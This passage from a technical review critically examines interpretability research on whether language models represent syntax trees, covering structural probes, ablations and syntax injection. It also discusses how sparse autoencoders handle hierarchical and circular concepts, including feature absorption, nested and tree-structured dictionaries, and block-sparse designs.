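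They then edited GPT-2's hidden states toward one reading before it predicted the continuation. Edits through the small network worked as predicted in several layers. The largest effect was in layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where the edit made continuations with a new subject about eight times as likely. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but eightfold is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of 20.) The edits did not have the predicted effect on continuations that fitted both readings or neither.

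Edits through the distance-based probe did not have the expected effect. Redundant copies are less likely to explain this result, because the researchers trained the editing probes with dropout. The experiment therefore supports the idea that GPT-2 uses partial parses, but not that it reads them from tree distances.

### Paths through small binary trees

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, May 2026) studies a task that cannot be done without a tree. The prompt contains a drawing of a complete binary tree with three or seven nodes, labelled with shuffled numbers. The model must write the shortest path from one node to another, or from one node through a second to a third. Suppose the root is 5, its children are 0 and 3, the children of 0 are 6 and 2, and those of 3 are 4 and 1. The path from 6 to 4 is 6 0 5 3 4.

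Dawes and colleagues collected the hidden states of the nodes in the final answer and reduced them to their first ten principal components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. One linear probe mapped these components to between two and five dimensions, where Euclidean distance was meant to equal tree distance. Another projected them onto a single direction to predict depth. The table shows results for each model's best layer. The distance error is the mean squared error on test examples.

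| Model | Correct paths | Distance error | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning model, 7B | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning model, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat model, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat model, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat model, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The probe fits plain distance rather than squared distance, and no arrangement of the seven-node tree can match plain distance exactly, because nodes 0 and 3 have three neighbours each. The unavoidable error is small, as one arrangement shows. It has the root at the origin, the root's children at (±1.05, 0, 0), one pair of leaves at (1.85, ±0.9, 0) and the other pair at (−1.85, 0, ±0.9). No distance is off by more than 0.21, and the mean squared error over all 21 pairs is 0.015. An answer like 6 0 5 3 4 is a chain, so its nodes can fit without any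 error. Nearly all of the measured 0.40 must therefore have another source.

Squared distance could fit the whole tree exactly, but only with six dimensions, one more than the largest probe had. The scores are also hard to compare with those of the structural probe, because squaring the distances changes the Pearson correlation used in *H-Probes* but not the Spearman correlation that Hewitt and Manning used.

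A good fit also does not show that the model itself arranges the nodes by plain distance. A linear map could produce the arrangement above from any seven linearly independent vectors, one for each place in the tree, as it could for a single short sentence.

### Tree distance or place in the answer

Testing the probes on deeper trees could rule out such a fit to seven fixed places. Dawes and colleagues trained the probes on trees of depth 1 and 2, then applied them to trees of depth 3 and 4. The distance correlation stayed high when the model's answer was correct, while the depth correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance depends on local relations between nodes, whereas depth needs a stable reference to the root.

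A simpler explanation is that the distance probe measures a node's position in the answer. In 6 0 5 3 4, nodes 6 and 3 are three edges apart in the tree and three places apart in the list, and the two distances match for every pair on a shortest path. Half of the examples were single shortest paths. The published results show the full pattern expected from a probe that tracked only list position. Such a probe would do well on these examples and transfer to deeper trees, but it would do worse on incorrect answers, where list positions no longer match the tree, and would reveal little about depth.

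The baseline, which shuffles the true nodes, cannot rule out this explanation, but paths with a detour could. In 6 0 2 0 5 3 4, which goes from 6 to 4 through 2, nodes 6 and 5 are two edges apart but four places apart in the list. Dawes and colleagues plot some paths that return to a node, but they chose these examples for their quality. A separate score for pairs like 6 and 5 would show which distance the probe follows.

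### What the ablation removed

The researchers removed a six-dimensional subspace, made up of five distance dimensions and the depth direction, from layer 31 of the 14B reasoning model while the model wrote its response. Accuracy on previously correct answers fell about as much as when they removed the first six principal components of the whole chain of thought. Removing the first six principal components of the node tokens lowered accuracy slightly more, and removing the entire hidden state reduced it to zero.

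The comparison with a random subspace is uninformative because six random directions out of the model's 5,120 hold about 0.1% of the variance on average, while the probe's six directions lie within ten that hold about 90%. The node-token components are a better baseline, and the probe's directions did no more harm than those. The two subspaces also overlap, because any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions.

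The main directions of variation among node tokens probably also carry the nodes' labels. If the ablation removes the information about which node is number 3, the model cannot write the path, even if its representation of the tree is intact. The ablation therefore shows that the task depends on the removed directions, but not that it depends on their tree geometry. Useful controls would be to remove six random directions from the same ten components and to test whether the model can still copy a list of nodes.

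Another result also suggests that removing the probe's directions affects the model's output because it removes variance, rather than because it removes the tree. Keeping 50 principal components instead of ten made the probe more accurate, but removing its directions then affected the output less. Dawes and colleagues attribute this to noise in the additional components. However, removing a more accurate probe's directions should have had a larger effect if the tree mattered, while a smaller effect is expected if variance mattered, since later components hold less of it. An edit that moved one node to another place in the tree and predicted the new path would be more convincing evidence that the model uses the tree, as with McCoy and colleagues' edits to role-filler codes.

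### Mathematics problems and other hierarchies

Dawes and colleagues also tried the probes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step of a solution depended on, and the probes had to recover the resulting graph from each step's average hidden state. In the 14B reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. A probe could predict depth from the step number alone in solutions where each step depends on the previous one, because the two are then the same.

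The reasoning model failed 20 of the 364 problems it had previously solved (5.49%) when the distance subspace was removed, compared with 10 (2.75%) when a random subspace was removed. Removing the distance and depth subspaces together led to only 16 failures, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance. The gap was much larger in the 14B chat model, where accuracy fell by 33.77 percentage points without the distance subspace and 6.23 without a random one, but the random control has the same weakness as before.

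On HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, the best correlations were 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. The ablation gave a usable result only for questions about the common ancestor of two nodes. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| | No ablation | Probe's subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before and after, of 33 | 33 | 17 | 24 |
| Wrong before, correct after, of 49 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
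| Total correct, of 82 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

Removing the probe's subspace changed many of the model's answers but not its overall accuracy. If the model needed that subspace to find common ancestors, its accuracy should have fallen.

### Supplying a tree from outside

Researchers can also edit a model's hidden states toward the correct tree and see whether it performs better. Tucker and colleagues did this to a question-answering model, using 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The edits improved its score without retraining. The model can evidently respond to a tree in this form, but the result doesn't show that it builds one without the edits.

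*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) trains an extra component that passes phrases from an external parser to the model. The paper tests it on BLiMP, which measures whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6% | 80.0% |
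| Further training without trees | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Further training with trees | 83.1% | 84.6% |

About half of Qwen's gain came from further training alone. The trees' content also mattered, since Qwen scored only 74.4% with random trees and 60.6% with permuted ones. On CoLA, another test of grammatical judgement, Qwen did worse with the trees than the original model, but Llama improved.

The gains on BLiMP suggest that the original models could benefit more from syntax, either because their own trees are incomplete or because they use those trees too little. After this training, structural probes also recovered more edges from the lower and upper layers. But Gao and colleagues had put the parser's output into those layers, so the probes may have been recovering the parser's tree instead of one the model had computed itself.

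## What sparse autoencoders do with concepts that are not single directions

A structural probe finds syntax trees because researchers train it on them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no such target, so researchers use it to learn which concepts a model represents when they don't have a list of candidates. An SAE can only describe a hidden state as a sum of directions, so it may miss structure that takes another form or break it into pieces.

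### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of strengths f, and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the hidden state:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Every entry in the dictionary thus has a fixed direction and, for each token, a strength. An entry is active if its strength is above zero. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to minimise

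|x − x̂|² + λ · (cost of the active entries)

where the cost is either the sum of the strengths or the number of active entries. Some designs have no cost term and simply keep the k largest strengths. After training, researchers read the texts on which an entry is most active and work out what it stands for.

The design of sparse autoencoders closely follows the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes that one fixed set of directions is enough for all texts and that only a few are active at once. The autoencoder also processes each token separately.

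### A taxonomy with three levels

Suppose a tree has a path from "animal" through "bird" to "owl", and a, b and o are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each concept adds a refinement to its parent, as in a Pythagorean embedding, so the hidden state is a for an animal that is not a bird, a + b for a bird that is not an owl, and a + b + o for an owl.

Two dictionaries with three entries each can reconstruct all these states perfectly. One has the entries a, b and o. The other has a, a + b and a + b + o, scaled to length 1.

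| Hidden state | a, b, o: active entries | Sum of strengths | a, a + b, a + b + o: active entries | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other bird | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Owl | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |

The first dictionary stores the edges of the tree and the second stores its nodes. The second has a lower penalty by either measure, and the difference grows with depth. An encoder can easily compute the strengths of its entries. For instance, the inner product of the hidden state with a − b is 0 for all birds and 1 for other animals, so it can serve as the strength of the first entry. A researcher who saw this entry respond to cats and trout would probably label it "animal", although it is inactive for every bird.

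Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They first produced it with artificial data, in which one concept occurred in 25% of the inputs and another in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the SAE recovered both. When the rarer concept occurred only with the more common one, the SAE learned one entry for their sum and another for the more common concept alone.

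The researchers looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words. Every word implies its first letter, so letters and words form a two-level hierarchy. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an entry seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short", where an entry for "short" was active instead. The direction of the "short" entry had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for an initial S, about a fifth of the main entry's cosine. But the "short" entry was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect vanished if the researchers first removed the part of the entry that pointed along the probe's direction, so the model was getting the letter from the entry for "short".

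Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active entries. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an entry to detect a concept such as deception, because the entry may be inactive on the specific kinds of deception that have their own entries. The entries' directions still reflect the hierarchy and show which concepts are related. In the example, the owl entry has a cosine of 0.82 with the bird entry and 0.58 with the animal entry.

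Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which one parent entry replaces those of its children. Suppose that k children are active at once and that each has the direction v + αr, where v belongs to the parent and the r's are perpendicular refinements. Using k child entries costs kλ. Using only the parent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², which is cheaper if

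λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With only one active child, no value of λ is high enough to cause this kind of merging, so the sparsity penalty should cause it only in hidden states that combine several siblings, such as apple, banana and pear. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the balance between parent and child directions followed the predicted order across WordNet families, with rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. However, adding a child's direction to the hidden state raised the model's preference for the parent category as much as adding the parent's direction did, so the intervention does not show that the model has a separate parent feature.

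### Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

The simplest remedy is to change the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) order the dictionary entries and require each of a series of nested groups to reconstruct the hidden state on its own. The first group contains only the first few entries, each later group adds more, and the last is the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors.

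Suppose the first group contains only the animal entry. For a bird, the first group's error is |b|² = 1 if this entry is active and |a + b|² = 2 if it is inactive. Excluding birds from "animal" now increases this error, which can outweigh the saving in sparsity. As a side effect, an early entry may point partly towards its most common children, since this also reduces the first group's error. These overlaps were small in a toy tree.

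Bussmann and colleagues compared the nested design with an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Both SAEs had 65,536 entries, with an average of 40 active per token. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting separates general entries from specific ones but doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds these parent-child links into the network. It treats "corgi" as "dog" plus a refinement that means "corgi, given dog", following the geometry Park and colleagues proposed for taxonomies. Each top-level entry has a small SAE, which runs only when that entry is active and selects a single child. On Gemma 2-2B,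 this design reconstructed hidden states better than an ordinary SAE, showed less absorption, and used more similar sets of entries for translations of the same text.

The design does not exactly reproduce Park and colleagues' geometry. Sixteen mutually exclusive categories should form a 15-dimensional simplex, but a small SAE with 16 children uses only four dimensions. The design also has only two levels, so it cannot represent the three-level chain from owl to bird to animal.

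*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows a hierarchy with more levels. An entry can be active only if its parent is, and training reassigns unused entries to other parents. Cao and colleagues show that this activation condition is not enough to identify a parent. In one of their SAEs, an entry for words like "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever an entry for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, although the two are unrelated. The researchers therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to match a probe trained to detect the child.

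By this standard, the Tree SAE found many more valid pairs in GPT-2 small than the other designs, although it left many entries unused and still contained some invalid pairs. The standard may be too strict. In the three-level example, o is the direction that separates owls from everything else with the widest margin, and it is perpendicular to a, so "animal" would fail as an ancestor of "owl". The SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), also designed for hierarchical concepts, had the best reconstruction in the comparison but more absorption than an ordinary SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy.

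### Days of the week

Some concepts need several dimensions even without a hierarchy. The clearest case is the days of the week. Lee and colleagues report that other researchers found them arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A single direction cannot represent this arrangement, because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved a hidden state in small steps from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's answer to "What day is it?" changed gradually.

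An SAE can encode a circle in two ways. The first uses three directions at angles of 120°, which together cover the whole plane, and any point on the circle needs at most two of them. (Two directions are not enough, because strengths cannot be negative.) The second uses a separate direction for each part of the circle, with only one active at a time. If points can lie anywhere on the circle, seven directions leave an average error of 6.5% of the squared length, and 18 reduce it to about 1%. The second method needs more directions but has fewer active at once, so a strong sparsity penalty favours it. A researcher would then find one direction for Tuesday and another for Wednesday, and neither would show that the days form a circle.

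Bhalla and colleagues study this choice for manifolds, by which they mean curved shapes with few dimensions. They model a hidden state as a sum of points, each on a different manifold. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs all of it. It tiles the manifold if different entries cover different regions. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many overlapping entries are active but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

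Good reconstruction provably leads to capture under certain conditions. For a manifold that spans k dimensions, k dictionary entries must span those dimensions, and the overlap between any two entries in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which for a circle means a cosine below 1/3. This condition rules out tiling from the start, since neighbouring entries have a cosine of 0.62 when seven are evenly spaced around a circle. The theorem also assumes an ideal encoder, which a trained SAE doesn't have.

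Their experiments are more informative about real SAEs. In artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, the SAE captured the manifolds best with about four active entries. With fewer, it broke them into pieces, and with more, it used redundant entries.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, including the nested type. For each manifold, they added entries one at a time and measured how much of its variance the group explained. The explained variance levelled off only when the group had far more entries than the manifold had dimensions. Non-negative activations account for only one extra entry, since they require k + 1 directions to cover k dimensions around the origin. For calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The nested SAE did not solve this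 problem and was not designed to, since a circle has no parent-child structure.

### Regrouping the entries

Despite these results, SAEs can preserve curved structures. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if x̂ is close to x, the shape must still be present in the reconstruction. It is spread over a group of entries, and a researcher who finds the group can recover the shape. When Bhalla and colleagues projected hidden states onto the space spanned by just three well-chosen entries, the arrangements of days and colours reappeared.

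Finding the group without labels is harder. Entries that tile a circle may point in quite different directions, so comparing directions did not reliably group the entries for days, colours and temperatures. Comparing when entries are active worked better, because entries for the same manifold tend to be active together or to exclude one another more than chance would predict. A statistical model of these pairwise dependencies recovered known manifolds and revealed a new one, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was.

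Regrouping could also explain why two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different entries. Individual entries matched poorly across the SAEs in this study, but the arrangement of points on a given manifold was similar. The SAEs may have divided the same shape in different ways.

Even so, Bhalla and colleagues regard regrouping as an unreliable workaround, because many entries respond to more than one concept. Regrouping also can't recover structure from the part of the data that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and most of their SAEs left 12% to 16% of the variance unexplained.

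### Blocks instead of single directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the unit of the dictionary from a direction to a block of several directions. Only the blocks with the greatest total strength are active, but within an active block every coordinate can take any value, including a negative one. A block of two directions can therefore represent a whole circle. The length of a block's vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and the vector's position shows which version of the concept is present.

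Three versions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that groups directions into blocks were tested on artificial sums of manifolds. The best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE's low score was expected, because each of its blocks has only one direction. The comparison shows that larger blocks keep a concept in one place. It doesn't show that the ordinary SAE lost the information, which may be spread across several of its directions.

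Comparing description lengths is fairer. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a hidden state, including a list of what is active. Listing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same capacity needs 239 bits to list 30 active entries out of 3,000. The blocks save bits overall only if the directions in a block tend to be active together. In the vision model DINOv3 they evidently do, since blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

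In InceptionV1, an older vision model, other researchers had found separate neurons and SAE entries for curves at different angles, but a single block covered all the angles. This is good evidence that the separate detectors belonged to one structure, though all the experiments on trained networks used vision models. A block with three directions is also too small for many taxonomies, since it can hold a simplex of at most four categories.

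### Why syntax trees have no entry

Blocks do not help with syntax trees, because a block-sparse dictionary still describes one token at a time. For "The cat chases the mouse", an SAE could have entries for animals, subjects, or words near the root of the tree. But the tree distance between "cat" and "chases" is a relation between two hidden states, so it cannot be an entry in a dictionary that describes each hidden state separately.

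A researcher could still calculate the distance from the two lists of strengths. If the reconstruction is accurate, the structural probe's prediction for words i and j is approximately

‖BD(fᵢ − fⱼ)‖²

since the constant vector d cancels. The tree therefore survives if the SAE preserves the 64 or so dimensions that the probe reads. Whether it does may depend on how the model assigns directions to edges. If every grammatical relation has a fixed direction, as the polar probe assumes, the dictionary can learn these directions. The first article in the example would then have active entries for "subject" and "determiner", and the second for "object" and "determiner". But if edges have new directions in each sentence, as in a random branch embedding, no direction recurs often enough to be worth an entry. The SAE would have to use dozens of entries for syntax alone or leave much of the tree out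 of its reconstruction.

Experiments on SAEs and grammar have mostly dealt with simpler properties than whole syntax trees. *RelP* (2025) uses SAE entries from Pythia-70M to trace how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. For this, the model needs the subject's number but not the rest of the tree. Studying agreement may not require an SAE either, since *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces most of the agreement signal in the larger Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trains small transformers on an artificial grammar, which gives every sentence a known tree, but it examines how SAEs represent parts of speech rather than the trees.

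Zhang and McCoy come closest to sentence structure with the SAE they derived from tensor products. It describes the vector at the full stop, so it covers the whole sentence. Each sentence has two nouns, each chosen from 77, and one of five verbs, so a dictionary with one entry per word and role needs only 159 entries. But the sentences all follow a fixed pattern in which only these three words vary, so they cannot show how a dictionary would handle trees of different shapes.

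None of these experiments measures how much of a dependency tree an SAE preserves. Researchers could run a trained structural probe on the reconstructions x̂, compare its UUAS with its score on the original hidden states, and train a new probe on the errors x − x̂. If the UUAS fell sharply on the reconstructions and the new probe could recover a tree from the errors, the SAE would be leaving out syntax. If the UUAS stayed the same, the strengths of the entries would still encode the tree, and researchers would then need to find which entries carry it.
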